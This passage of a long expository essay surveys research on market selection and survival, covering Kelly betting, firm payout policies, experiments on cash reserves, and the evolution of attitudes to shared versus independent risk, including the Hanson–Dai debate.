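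If there were a security that paid only when the asset merely doubled, the accurate trader could buy it cheaply from the optimist and eventually take the optimist's money. The example also depends on relative risk aversion below 1. If it is above 1, a trader who expects a higher return feels rich enough to save less, so optimism would ruin him instead.

Markets can also be incomplete because lenders limit what people may borrow. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, simulates an economy in which households must put up collateral, and finds that those with inaccurate expectations survive. Incompleteness seems the most realistic explanation for how mistaken agents last, because real markets don't offer a bet on every outcome. It protects overoptimistic savers from better-informed rivals but doesn't help an agent that stakes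 everything on one outcome and loses.

### Very many traders

Massari (2014), in the preliminary draft *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, compares two groups in an economy with a continuum of traders, which approximates a very large number of them. The skilled traders start by treating every probability of heads as equally likely and update by Bayes' rule. Each unskilled trader believes in one fixed probability and never changes it. Together the unskilled traders cover every possible value, so someone among them is right by accident.

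Both groups are equally patient, and as groups they bet alike. If relative risk aversion is 1, both survive. If it is above 1, only the skilled survive, and if it is below 1, only the unskilled do. Nearly every unskilled trader thinks that prices are wrong and sees an opportunity to profit, which makes him save more than a skilled trader when relative risk aversion is below 1. At a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the ratio of the skilled group's consumption to the unskilled group's falls slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, to about a tenth after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000.

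The unskilled group's gains go to the few members whose fixed belief happens to match the frequency of heads, while the others lose nearly everything to them. Prices still end up accurate because the winners' beliefs fitted the results.

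## Firms that maximize profit and firms that last

Traders who save more can grow richer than traders who bet better. A firm also chooses how much to save when it divides its earnings between its reserves and its owners, and this choice is a problem for Friedman's claim that only profit maximizers survive competition. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, conclude that firms that maximize profit are the least likely to survive.

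### Why the profit maximizer runs out of cash

In their model, a firm holds cash. Its earnings average a positive amount μ a year, with variance σ². The owner may take cash out at any time. If the cash runs out, the firm closes for good.

Dutta and Radner assume that a firm's owner maximizes the expected value of his payouts, each discounted at an interest rate r for the time he has to wait. If he maximized earnings instead, the best policy would be never to pay anything out, because a larger reserve keeps the firm earning for longer. Dutta and Radner find this unacceptable because investors would never get anything.

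To find his best policy, let V(y) be what the firm is worth to him when it holds y in cash. While he takes nothing out, this value has to grow on average at the rate of interest:

rV = μV′ + ½σ²V″.

Exponentials e^(xy) solve the equation when ½σ²x² + μx − r = 0, which has a positive root θ and a negative root −λ. A firm without cash is worth nothing, so V(0) = 0, which leaves

V(y) = C(e^(θy) − e^(−λy)).

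Suppose the owner pays himself everything above some threshold b. At the threshold, an extra dollar goes straight to him, so V′(b) = 1 and C = 1/(θe^(θb) + λe^(−λb)). The best threshold makes C as large as possible. That happens where θ²e^(θb) = λ²e^(−λb), or

b = 2 ln(λ/θ)/(θ + λ).

A firm that earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, has a threshold of about $8.4 million when the interest rate is 5%. When the firm is almost out of cash, one more dollar raises its value by about $8, because it may save the firm from ruin. With $4 million in reserve, another dollar adds $1.60. At $8.4 million, another dollar adds only $1, so the owner would rather withdraw it.

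But a capped reserve eventually runs out. The firm that bet $1 a round and never kept more than $5 lasts 121 years on average if it starts with a full reserve, and fewer than one in a thousand such firms would survive 1,000 years.

The firm eventually fails because the owner keeps withdrawing cash, not because he overbets. Dutta and Radner also let him choose between activities with different average earnings and variances. When cash is nearly gone, he picks the activity with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, as someone who cared only about survival would. He takes on more risk as the reserve grows, and at the threshold he picks the activity with the highest average earnings, whatever its variance.

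The result requires the firm's opportunities to be limited. Dutta and Radner assume that a dollar kept in the business adds less to its yearly earnings than the interest on a dollar. A Kelly gambler, by contrast, can stake every extra dollar at the same odds, so he has no reason to stop accumulating. Radner (1996), in *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, extends the result to firms whose size varies and finds an exception. If the owner cannot take money out as fast as the firm earns it on average, cash can build up beyond the threshold and the firm may last forever.

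### Firms that hold money back and still find investors

Suppose the owner instead draws a fixed amount w each year, less than average earnings. A firm with y in cash then has a chance of

1 − e^(−2(μ − w)y/σ²)

of never failing. This is the gambler's ruin formula again, with the payout subtracted from the edge. The table shows the same firm under four policies, starting each time with $8.4 million.

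| Payout policy | Chance of never failing | Present value of payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $8.4 million | 0 | $20.0 million |
| $750,000 a year | 65% | $12.9 million |
| $500,000 a year | 88% | $9.4 million |
| Nothing | 98.5% | 0 |

Dutta and Radner argue that long-lived firms can raise money without maximizing profit, because a firm only has to match what investors can earn elsewhere. If firms differ in productivity, the least productive firm that still attracts money sets that return, and more productive firms can match it even if they earn less than they could.

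In their example, a firm uses this room by copying the profit maximizer's payouts but handing over only part of each one. If investors accept nine tenths, they get a present value of $18 million instead of $20 million, and the manager keeps the last tenth in the firm and takes nothing for himself. On the day the profit maximizer would have gone bankrupt, this firm still has savings averaging $13 million. If it draws $500,000 a year from then on, it has a 76% chance of never failing. Holding back only one cent of each dollar gives it a chance of about one in four. Investors give up so little for this safety because most of the failures it prevents are so far away that, discounted at 5%, they barely affect present value.

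The result still holds when new firms keep entering. Suppose ten firms start every year, and nine maximize profit while one holds back a tenth. The number of profit maximizers levels off at about 1,100, when yearly failures match the nine arrivals. The cautious firms that never fail accumulate at about three every four years and eventually make up nearly the whole population. But with these numbers, they take about 1,400 years to outnumber the profit maximizers. The theorem is about the very long run, and no industry has existed that long in anything like the same form.

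It also counts firms rather than money. By the time the profit-maximizing firm fails, it has paid its owner $130 million on average, which he can use to start other firms. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which cautious firms come to dominate the population while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. Those profit maximizers would win under the definitions used for traders, which go by shares of wealth.

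### Rescue, takeover and imitation

The rule that a firm without cash must close seems the most doubtful part of the model. With $8.4 million of new cash, the bankrupt firm would be worth $20 million again, so a single rescue is worthwhile unless lawyers, advisers and worse financial terms cost more than $11.6 million. Dutta and Radner accept that a firm which can always refinance will survive, but they argue that each rescue may cost more than the last, until the owners prefer to scrap the business. They also suggest that investors who cannot observe what a manager does may have good reason to dismiss him after heavy enough losses. Profit-maximizing managers would then disappear whether or not their firms survived.

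A cautious firm that piles up cash it has no use for is a tempting takeover target, because a buyer can pay the cash out and switch to the profit-maximizing policy. Dutta and Radner think the cost of a takeover battle would still allow some hoarding, though perhaps less than without the threat.

Imitation could restore Friedman's conclusion. If anyone could instantly make any number of copies of the most productive firm, investors would have no reason to put money into a firm that did not maximize profit. But any delay in copying, however short, gives the better firms some room at the start not to maximize profit.

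### Firms that grow from their own profits

Earlier models had supported Friedman. Blume and Easley recount that Sidney Winter, in work from 1964 and 1971 and in a 1982 book with Richard Nelson, described firms that grow by reinvesting their earnings. In these models, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. Profit maximizers earn the most, so they grow fastest and take over. If two firms start at the same size and reinvest everything, one earning 10% a year on its capital and the other 8%, the first will be more than six times as large as the second after a century.

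Nelson and Winter's theory does not contradict Dutta and Radner's, because the two use "profit" differently. Nelson and Winter mean earnings, which firms reinvest, while Dutta and Radner mean what the owners take out. A firm that maximizes payouts to its owners stops growing when further growth costs them too much.

Nelson and Winter saw a difficulty in their own argument, because the most profitable decision rule may depend on market conditions, which change as firms grow. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices respond to that growth. In their model, each firm belongs to one capitalist, who decides each round how much to consume and how much to reinvest. There is no lending or randomness, and firms can expand without raising their unit costs. Among equally patient owners with the same technology, those whose firms do not maximize profit vanish.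 A more patient owner can make up for a worse decision rule by reinvesting more, as a patient trader can make up for worse bets.

The surviving firms may still serve the economy badly. In one example, consumers want two goods in nearly fixed proportions, say bread and butter, and four firms make them from the same input.

| Firm | Bread per unit of input | Butter per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
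| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A and B together are more efficient than the others. If A gets 26% of the input and B the rest, they make as much bread per unit of input as D and 9% more butter. But when bread and butter are poor enough substitutes for each other, C and D drive A and B out of the market.

This happens because prices never settle. After a good round, A expands and floods the market with bread, so the price collapses and A makes a loss. Butter makers then expand, and butter becomes too cheap. Suppose bread alternates between $2 and 20 cents while butter does the reverse, and a unit of input costs $1. Over two rounds, a dollar reinvested in D becomes $1.08, compared with 88 cents in C, 81 cents in A and 60 cents in B. A and B do better than D in good rounds but lose more in bad ones, for the same reason that a gambler who bets too much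 loses money on a favourable coin. A merged firm that split its input equally between A's and B's methods would turn the dollar into $1.40. Blume and Easley also conclude that a merger would save the efficient firms. Without one, even a newcomer that enters a market of C and D with A's technology and a third of all the capital ends up losing that capital.

Outside finance does not reliably help the market select firms that maximize profit. If all investors foresaw prices correctly, no firm that failed to maximize profit would ever get money, so competition would have none to eliminate. Investors who are wrong about prices can keep such firms alive for as long as their own money lasts. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor with mistaken beliefs puts part of his money into an inefficient firm. A second investor always expects the prices that would hold if nobody made mistakes,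 and he takes over the market only if he starts with more than 99.94% of the wealth. With less, his forecasts are wrong too, because they leave out the first investor's mistakes.

Blume and Easley leave out random shocks, which Dutta and Radner's result depends on. They conjecture that with shocks, competition would favour firms with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, which would be Kelly's rule applied to firms. That sounds plausible where firms reinvest and can keep expanding at the same rate of return. It wouldn't apply to Dutta and Radner's firms, which have run out of good uses for their cash.

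### Harming a rival more than oneself

A firm can also outlast profit maximizers by giving up profit to hurt them. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) shows that this can work when firms have market power, meaning that one firm's actions affect the others' prices.

Suppose two firms can make a product at no cost per unit, and its price is $12 minus the total number of units they sell. If each sells four units, the price is $4 and each earns $16, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one of them raises its output to six units, the price falls to $2, so it earns $12 and its rival earns $8. If each firm also has fixed costs of $10, the rival loses $2 while the firm that expanded still makes a profit of $2.

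The aggressor is less safe than when both firms had $6 to spare, but it is safer than its rival. Schaffer calls this behaviour spiteful. It is one of the few ways that aggression itself improves a firm's position, and it does not involve taking larger gambles. It also needs a market with few firms. Among a thousand sellers, two extra units would barely move the price, so the spiteful firm would hurt itself and have almost no effect on its rivals.

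### People who keep too much in reserve

Dutta and Radner's result requires that some people run firms cautiously enough to last. Oprea ran a laboratory version of their model (*Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, 2014) and found that many participants were that cautious, even when it cost them money.

Each player managed a cash account that moved up or down by a fixed amount five times a second, slightly more often up than down. At the start of a period the player set a threshold, and the computer paid the player everything above it. If the account hit zero, the player was bankrupt until the next period. Periods ended at random, and any cash still in the account was lost. This gave players a reason to take money early, as interest does for a firm's owner. Players earned only what they had withdrawn, and they kept it even if they went bankrupt.

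Oprea compared two settings in which the optimal threshold was 7 units. A player who used that threshold would usually survive until the period ended in one setting, but only 15% of the time in the other. Players moved decisively toward the optimal threshold in the safer setting, but kept far too much cash throughout the session in the riskier one.

Oprea's online supplement reports a version of the experiment with 34 players and an optimal threshold of about 11, which gives a 33% chance of surviving the period. After more than 40 periods of practice, the median threshold was still 23 among players who ran four accounts at once and 24.5 among those who ran one. By the formula for V, a threshold of 24 gives expected withdrawals about an eighth lower than the optimal one does, and it raises the chance of survival to over 70%. Running four accounts made no significant difference, although it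 gave players four times as much feedback and made each bankruptcy matter less.

Risk aversion cannot explain this, because the cash left in the account is the cash at risk. A player who wanted certain earnings would withdraw everything at once and accept bankruptcy. Oprea calculates that moderately risk-averse players should choose thresholds below 7 when survival is unlikely, but the players in the experiment did the opposite. Another 130 players, who could change their threshold during the period, showed the same pattern. Those with a good chance of surviving came close to the optimum, while the others stayed well above it. Players seem to have treated bankruptcy as a failure in itself.

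If managers share this bias, some firms will follow policies that let them last. But the players had no rivals and no investors to satisfy, so the experiment does not show whether such firms would find funding.

### Why fast growth is hard to read

Records of which firms grew quickly and which later closed are a poor test of whether aggressive firms die young, because a firm's growth is weak evidence of how much it risked. Suppose a firm stakes a fifth of its capital on each of five tosses of the 60% coin and wins all five. It grows to about two and a half times its original size. So does a firm that stakes half its capital each time and wins four of the five. The first firm staked the Kelly fraction, and the second overbet. If the two policies are equally common, overbettors make up about 77% of the firms with this much growth, but the growth figures don't show which firms they are.

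Closures are just as ambiguous. One of two firms with the same policy may close because it had worse luck. The owner of a closed firm may also have taken out many times what he put in, like the owner who collected $130 million. A higher closure rate among fast growers could therefore reflect recklessness, bad luck or a sensible decision to take the money and stop. Telling these apart would require knowing what each firm staked and what odds it faced at the time. Accounts may show roughly what a firm staked, but not the odds.

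## Shared and independent risks in reproducing populations

The gamblers, traders and firms in the earlier sections do not reproduce. When agents reproduce, a gamble that would eventually ruin any one of them can be the best policy for their type, as long as they do not all win or lose together.

Suppose an organism reproduces once and dies, leaving two offspring with a probability of 60% and none with a probability of 40%, an average of 1.2. These are the same odds the all-in gambler faces. If the risk is shared, as in a drought, a single coin toss decides the outcome for every member, and the whole type dies out at the first tails, however many members it has. If the risks are independent, each member has its own toss. A thousand members then leave about 1,200 offspring, and luck rarely moves that total by more than 60. After 100 generations there are typically about 83 billion members.

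A more cautious type stakes a fifth, so its members leave an average of 1.2 offspring after heads and 0.8 after tails. With independent coins, it grows by 4% a generation, and a thousand members become only about 50,000 in the same time. With a shared coin, it grows by 2% a generation, while the all-in type soon disappears.

Independent risks average out only in a large population. Each organism is in effect a unit staked separately, so the gambler's ruin formula applies. It gives a two-in-three chance that the line of a single all-in founder dies out, and a 1.7% chance that the lines of ten such founders all die out.

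### Geometric mean fitness

Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, explains why biologists who study changing environments multiply reproductive success across generations instead of adding it. Suppose each member of one type leaves two offspring in one generation and three in the next, while each member of another type leaves one and then four. Both types average 2.5 offspring, but in the sixth generation a founder of the first type has 216 descendants and a founder of the second has 64.

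A type's geometric mean fitness is the constant number of offspring per generation that would have produced the same total. It is 2.45 for the first type and 2 for the second. The logarithm of this mean is the growth rate used earlier for wealth.

Lewontin and Cohen showed in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (1969) that a population with a low geometric mean growth rate can die out even as its expected size grows very large. Stearns also cites John Gillespie, who wrote in 1974 that a good year does not make up for a bad one, and Michael Bulmer, who wrote in 1985 that the type with the higher geometric mean "will almost certainly predominate in the distant future."

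In 1996 the economist Arthur Robson drew out what this means for attitudes to risk. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate his result with a type whose members leave f₁ or f₂ offspring with equal probability. If the risks are independent and the population is large, half the members get each number in every generation. If the risk is shared, everyone gets f₁ in about half the generations and f₂ in the others. The growth rates are

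independent risk: ln((f₁ + f₂)/2)

shared risk: (ln f₁ + ln f₂)/2

The shared rate is lower unless f₁ and f₂ are equal. Natural selection should therefore make individuals more averse to shared risks than to independent ones that are just as dangerous to them personally.

A shared risk can slow a population's growth much more than an independent risk that is equally dangerous to each individual. In one of Robson and Robalino's calculations, a catastrophe has a 1% chance of striking each year and kills 97% of the population. It adds slightly less than one percentage point to each individual's yearly risk of death. If those deaths were independent, they would lower the population's annual growth rate by about one percentage point. Because they happen all at once, they lower it by 3.5 points.

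### Sinn's proof

In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, Hans-Werner Sinn (2003) asked which attitude to risk would spread if parents chose between gambles over resources and their number of surviving children were proportional to those resources. He assumed that everyone in a gene pool has the same luck within a generation and that luck is independent between generations.

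Sinn compared a population that maximizes the expected logarithm of offspring with one that chooses differently. The first population's expected lead, measured in logarithms, grows in proportion to the number of generations T, while the standard deviation of the lead grows only with the square root of T. A lead of zero therefore falls more and more standard deviations below the expected lead. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random quantity falls k or more standard deviations below its average is at most 1/k², so the chance that the second population is not behind goes to zero. The first eventually makes up nearly all of the combined population, even if the second maximizes the expected number of offspring.

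Sinn treats extinction separately, because no growth rate can make up for a fixed chance of dying out in every generation. He quotes a biologist's remark that none of our trillions of ancestors died before reproducing. This is poor evidence that our ancestors were careful, because it would also be true if they had been reckless and lucky.

Sinn acknowledges that his result depends on individuals sharing the same luck. He thinks individuals can be fairly risk-neutral when risks are more or less independent across a large gene pool, and he suggests that this may help explain why people risk their lives for their communities and leave many personal risks uninsured.

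### Hanson's forecast

The economist Robin Hanson has tried to use such results to predict what creatures will want in a competitive future. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), he cited Robson's paper and suggested that its result may explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. But people may have other reasons, such as feeling in control when they drive.

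In his 2008 blog post *Evolved Desires*, he expected selection to produce creatures that are indifferent to contests within their own lineage, since relatives win whatever the loser loses, but strongly averse to risks that affect the whole lineage. He argued that they would have logarithmic preferences about those shared risks. He also claimed that almost any preference over the distant future leads to logarithmic preferences over each short step toward it, if there are many steps.

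Carl Shulman objected that the proofs concern infinitely many gambles, whereas a lineage can win only a finite amount of resources. He argued that a 1% chance of taking everything is worth as much to a lineage as a certain 1% share. Hanson answered that a battle for the solar system would be only one of many events that could wipe out a lineage over a trillion years, and that selection cannot have shaped a special attitude to the last such event because no last event has happened before. That seems right, but for the same reason selection cannot have favoured a logarithmic attitude to that event either. At most, creatures might apply the attitude they had evolved for ordinary risks.

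### Wei Dai's example

In the comments on Hanson's post, Wei Dai tested the argument with a numerical example. In each of 3,000 periods, every member of an asexual species can be cautious and leave 100 offspring, or take a risk and leave either 1 or 1,000 with equal chances. Everyone who takes the risk in a given period gets the same result.

The risky type multiplies by an average of about 500 a period and the cautious type by 100, so after 30 periods the risky type's expected population is about 10²¹ times larger. But its geometric mean is √(1 × 1,000), or about 32. To be ahead after 30 periods, it needs at least 21 good ones, which happens about 2% of the time. After 3,000 periods, its chance of being ahead is less than one in 10⁷⁰.

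Dai concluded that Hanson's claim about preferences is false as stated. A creature that cares only about its expected number of descendants after 3,000 periods should take the risk every time, and the same holds for any number of periods. I think Dai is clearly right, and Samuelson had made the same point about investors like Tom. Dai also concluded that Sinn's theorem still holds, because it concerns which type becomes common, not what any creature ought to want. The exchange also touched on whether a type that dominates most possible worlds counts as more successful than one with a larger average.

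Hanson and Dai then examined the assumption that the risk is shared. If each creature's result were independent of the others', the risky type would multiply by about 500 each period and far outgrow the cautious type.

### A population in two halves

Most real risks lie somewhere between these extremes, and it takes surprisingly little independence to reverse the result. Suppose the risky population lives in two halves, each with its own luck, and the halves pool their offspring after every period and divide them equally again. A quarter of the time both halves do well and the population multiplies by 1,000. A quarter of the time both do badly and it stays the same size. Half the time one does well and the other badly, and it multiplies by 500.5. The typical factor is

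1,000^(1/4) × 1^(1/4) × 500.5^(1/2) ≈ 126,

which already beats the cautious type's 100.

| Independent groups that pool every period | Typical factor of the risky type |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 126 |
| 3 | 240 |
| 10 | 470 |
| Very many | 500 |

The relevant number is how many groups face independent risks, so a thousand creatures that all fail together, as copies of one AI model might, belong in the first row.

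Pooling the halves matters as much as splitting them. If they never mix, each typically multiplies by 32 a period, and before long nearly everyone lives in whichever half was luckier, so almost the whole population again depends on a single coin. Pooling moves half of the lucky group's offspring to the other place, where they may escape the next bad period. The halves must also pool often. If they do so only every second period, the population typically multiplies by 93 a period, and the cautious type wins.

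More groups can delay this outcome but cannot prevent it. If the risky population consists of a thousand groups that never mix, at least one of them will almost certainly have 21 good periods out of the first 30, which is enough to put the whole population ahead of an equally large cautious one. After 300 periods, the chance that the risky population is still ahead is about one in 500,000.

### Do growing lineages escape shared risk?

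Dai argued that growth itself has the effect of pooling. As a lineage grows, it can send its members to different places or have them live in different ways, so their risks have less in common. He imagined populations that split in two whenever they reach a certain size, after which the parts face independent risks and each behaves like a single organism. A good period turns one group into a thousand, which face independent risks in the next period, so the risky type's growth factor approaches 500 even though the groups never recombine.

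He could think of only one kind of risk in our ancestors' environment that a lineage could not reduce by having more descendants, a catastrophe that killed everyone, such as a supernova or a large asteroid strike. He thought that being averse to such a risk would have made no difference anyway. He concluded that evolution probably did not give people a general aversion to gambles over the number of their descendants, though it may have produced specific defences against particular dangers.

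Hanson replied that any risk can be divided into a shared part and an independent part. He argued that since everyone agrees creatures should be nearly risk-neutral about the independent part, a model of fully shared risk is the right tool for studying the shared part. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he treated the difference between the two kinds of risk as a detail compared with the broader claim that evolved descendants will value having more descendants. But in Dai's example, the risky type's growth factor is 32 if the risk is shared and 500 if it is independent.

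Dai's asteroid example leaves out events that kill most but not all of a population. Robson and Robalino mention a 2023 genetic study estimating that the population of our ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago and stayed there for about 100,000 years. If that estimate is right, spreading out did not protect them from a very large shared loss.

Even so, an occasional shared loss need not make caution the better policy, and how often such losses happen matters less than whether anyone survives them. Suppose the risky type has very many groups and multiplies by 500 in most periods, but in one period out of ten a disaster leaves every risk-taker with a single offspring. Its typical factor is still about 270, and the disaster would have to come more than once in four periods for the cautious type to grow faster. If the disaster left no offspring,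 however, the risky type would almost surely die out eventually, no matter how rare the disaster was.

Dai also doubted that a single utility function could describe what evolution favours. Suppose the risk in his example is shared in odd periods and independent in even ones. A type that is cautious in odd periods and takes the risk in even ones typically multiplies by 224 a period, compared with 100 for constant caution and 126 for constant risk-taking. To succeed, a creature has to judge how far its relatives face the same danger and adjust its attitude to risk accordingly. Dai therefore preferred to say that evolution selects strategies. Hanson thought that preferences could treat the shared and independent parts of a risk differently.

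### Spreading the bets within a type

A type can also reduce a shared risk without its members moving, if they do different things. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Dan Cohen, in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), modelled an annual plant whose seeds either sprout in a given year or stay dormant in the soil, where some of them die. He worked out what fraction should sprout to maximize the seed population's long-run growth rate.

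The best share of seeds to sprout each year is a Kelly fraction. Suppose a seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a drought, each kind of year is equally likely, and all dormant seeds survive. If a share g sprouts, the number of seeds multiplies by 1 + 3g in a good year and by 1 − g in a drought. These are the factors for a gambler who stakes a share g of his wealth on an even chance that pays three to one, so the best share is a third, and the number of seeds typically grows by 15% a year. If a tenth of the dormant seeds die each year, slightly more should sprout (35%), and growth falls to 8%.

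The same idea improves on both policies in Dai's example when the risk is fully shared. If each member of a type takes the risk with a probability of 45%, the population multiplies by about 505 in a good period and 55.5 in a bad one. Its typical growth factor is 167, compared with 100 for a type that is always cautious and 32 for one that always takes the risk. Each generation has to choose afresh, because if offspring repeated their parents' choices, the type would split into a cautious line and a risky one.

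In such a population, no individual can expect to have more offspring, relative to the population's average, by behaving differently. A risk-taker gets 1,000/505 of the average in a good period and 1/55.5 in a bad one, while a cautious member gets 100/505 and 100/55.5. Both average to one. Robson and Robalino report a 2001 model by Philip Curry in which the winning type maximizes this relative number. A child counts for more when other families have few, so an individual gains less from prospering in the same periods as everyone else.

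Members could also reach the right mixture by having different fixed attitudes. In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021), people judge independent gambles by one utility function and shared gambles by another that is more averse to risk and varies from person to person. The boldest members are therefore more willing to take shared risks than the type as a whole.

### Slow cells in yeast

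Biologists can look for bet-hedging in laboratory microbes. Genetically identical yeast cells grow at very different speeds even in the same dish. The experiment in *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* (2012) used a microscope to measure the growth of tens of thousands of tiny colonies, then exposed them to heat that killed many of them. Slow growers were more likely to survive, as were cells with more Tsl1, a protein that helps yeast make a protective sugar. Older cells tended to contain more Tsl1.

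This is what one would expect if slow cells act as the clone's reserve. Suppose fast cells double every round, slow cells do not divide, and one round in a hundred brings a heat shock that kills all the fast cells. With no slow cells, the average growth factor is 1.98, and the first shock wipes out the clone. If 2% of cells are slow at the start of each round, the average factor falls to 1.96, but the geometric mean rises from zero to 1.89.

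The yeast paper's definition of bet-hedging requires both changes, a lower arithmetic mean and a higher geometric one. To prove bet-hedging, the paper also requires that the cells be genetically identical, that they can switch between states and back, and that the environment change so unpredictably that sensing the danger and reacting to it would be a net disadvantage. The link between slow growth and survival meets only part of this standard, because showing that the mixture is advantageous also requires knowing how often yeast encounters such heat outside the laboratory. *Adaptive noise* notes that biologists often describe variety among microbes as bet-hedging, apparently just because the variety exists.

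### Where the geometric mean misleads

Stearns, citing Samuelson, warns that risk-prone types could stay ahead for hundreds or even thousands of generations if very bad generations are rare. For example, if two types start with equal numbers and one grows 1% faster per generation but dies out in a drought that comes every thousand generations, that type will be about 21,000 times as numerous as its rival just before the drought.

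Small populations are another exception, because individual luck can matter more than shared risks such as the weather. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* discusses a case in which two types' geometric mean fitnesses differ by about 0.01, and the type more likely to take over depends on whether the population is larger or smaller than about 100.

Inheritance can make independent risk even more favourable. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) models a population in which founders' outcomes are independent but offspring tend to share their parent's outcome. If offspring in Dai's example inherited their parent's outcome completely, half the families would multiply by 1,000 every period and soon make up nearly the whole population. The population's growth factor would approach 1,000, twice the arithmetic mean. Such a gamble is worth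 taking even if almost every family that takes it stays small.

In 2013 Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes raised a more basic challenge with a model in which births and deaths happen continuously and do not depend on age. A shared shock changes the birth rate for a while, and rates add up over time, so the population grows at the average of the good and bad rates. Independent shocks give the same growth rate, so independence has no advantage. Robson and Larry Samuelson replied in 2019 that the advantage generally returns when fertility or mortality depends on age, although independent risk is not always better. Animals cannot reproduce at birth, and Robson and Robalino argue that this delay has much the same effect as separate generations.

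### Do people dislike sharing a risk?

Robson and Robalino think only evidence about behaviour can settle which model is closer to reality. They describe a 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino in which each player stacked up to 50 boxes before a laser fired at a random height. The player earned a fixed sum for each box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral player would stack 25 boxes, but players who were alone with the laser stacked 19.5 on average.

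In one variant, a player's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and a single laser decided all 31 payoffs. The player's own chances were the same as before, but players took less risk. To test whether they were only reluctant to gamble with other people's money, another variant had players choose just for themselves while facing the same laser as 30 others. They were again more cautious than when alone. The extra caution disappeared when Oprea and Robalino hung the player's stack from the ceiling, so that the player tended to win when the others lost.

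This pattern fits Robson's prediction, and the effect was statistically significant but small. By Robson and Robalino's figures, choosing for the group raised relative risk aversion from 0.26 to about 0.27. For a typical player, that is a difference of about a fifth of a box. They compare the effect with the usual difference between men and women in such tasks.

The experiment also cannot show where the dislike of shared risk comes from. Curry's winning type cares about its offspring relative to everyone else's, and someone who had merely learned to enjoy coming out ahead of others would make the same choices, because both prefer to win when others lose.

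## What it means to dominate: the typical outcome, the average and the single prize

In Dai's example, the risky type had by far the larger expected population, yet the cautious type was almost certain to end up more numerous. Which type wins therefore depends on whether winning means having the most members left, owning the most wealth as a group, or producing the single richest member. It can also depend on when the race stops.

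### A race between two million agents

Suppose a million agents bet all their money on each toss of the 60% coin, and another million bet a fifth of theirs, the Kelly fraction. Every agent starts with $1, tosses its own coin and keeps its own winnings. The table shows how many of the agents who bet everything are expected to still have money, rounded to whole agents, and the total that many agents would own.

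| Tosses | Reckless agents left | Their wealth | Wealth of the cautious million | Reckless share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77,760 | $2.5 million | $1.2 million | 67% |
| 10 | 6,047 | $6.2 million | $1.5 million | 81% |
| 20 | 37 | $39 million | $2.2 million | 95% |
| 27 | 1 | $134 million | $2.9 million | 98% |
| 40 | 0 | $0 | $4.8 million | 0% |

After 20 tosses, almost everyone who still has money is cautious, but reckless agents hold 95% of the money. The 37 reckless agents who survive have just over $1 million each. The luckiest cautious agents, who also threw 20 heads in a row, have $38 each.

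The reckless group's lead grows until its last member goes broke. There is a 36% chance that the whole group is broke by toss 27, and about a one in 750 chance that anyone is left after toss 40. A reckless group ten times as large would last only four or five tosses longer.

Milder overbetting can keep a group ahead for much longer. An agent that stakes half its wealth on each toss typically loses about 3.3% of its wealth per toss, so nearly all such agents end up with almost nothing. But a million of them would together hold more wealth than the cautious million for several hundred tosses, because a few that got unusually many heads would own almost all of the group's wealth.

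Who wins therefore depends on when the betting ends. Shulman points out that a lineage can win only a finite amount. If the world holds only $30 million, the two groups will have claimed all of it by about toss 19, and about 61 reckless agents will own 94% of it. If those agents can stop betting and keep their winnings, the reckless have won for good, but if they keep staking everything, the cautious will outlast them. Kelly's theorem does not determine who is ahead when a deadline, a monopoly or a shortage of further prizes ends the betting early.

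### Most possible worlds or the richest ones

The same table can describe a million possible worlds instead of a million pairs of agents. Each world contains one reckless and one cautious investor who bet on the same coin. The 37 reckless survivors now live in 37 different worlds, and in each of the other 999,963 the cautious investor owns everything.

Hanson and Dai argued over this case after Hanson predicted in *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that funds following something close to the Kelly rule will eventually dominate financial prices unless the world coordinates to block them. By the Kelly rule he meant investing in proportion to expected payouts, as the term is used in evolutionary finance. He thought a century of large financial markets had not been nearly long enough for such funds to take over. He thought the main obstacle was that funds must be able and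 willing to reinvest most of their gains. Once they took over, he expected huge booms and crashes to disappear and interest rates to fall dramatically.

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Dai pointed out that "win" here means owning the market in most possible worlds. Investors who maximize expected wealth would instead own it in the few worlds that turn out extremely rich. He asked why anyone should care more about "dominating in most possible worlds" than about taking over the few that are "really worth taking over". Perhaps Hanson just preferred to dominate in most worlds, and someone with a different psychology could legitimately prefer the few rich ones.

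Hanson agreed that creatures that consistently maximize expected distant returns will have the highest expected returns, but he replied that we have little reason to expect selection to produce them. This seems right as a forecast, because someone who watches a single market in which every reckless investor bets on the same coin will almost surely see the cautious ones win. But it does not answer Dai's question about what to prefer, where Samuelson's objection to the Kelly rule still stands.

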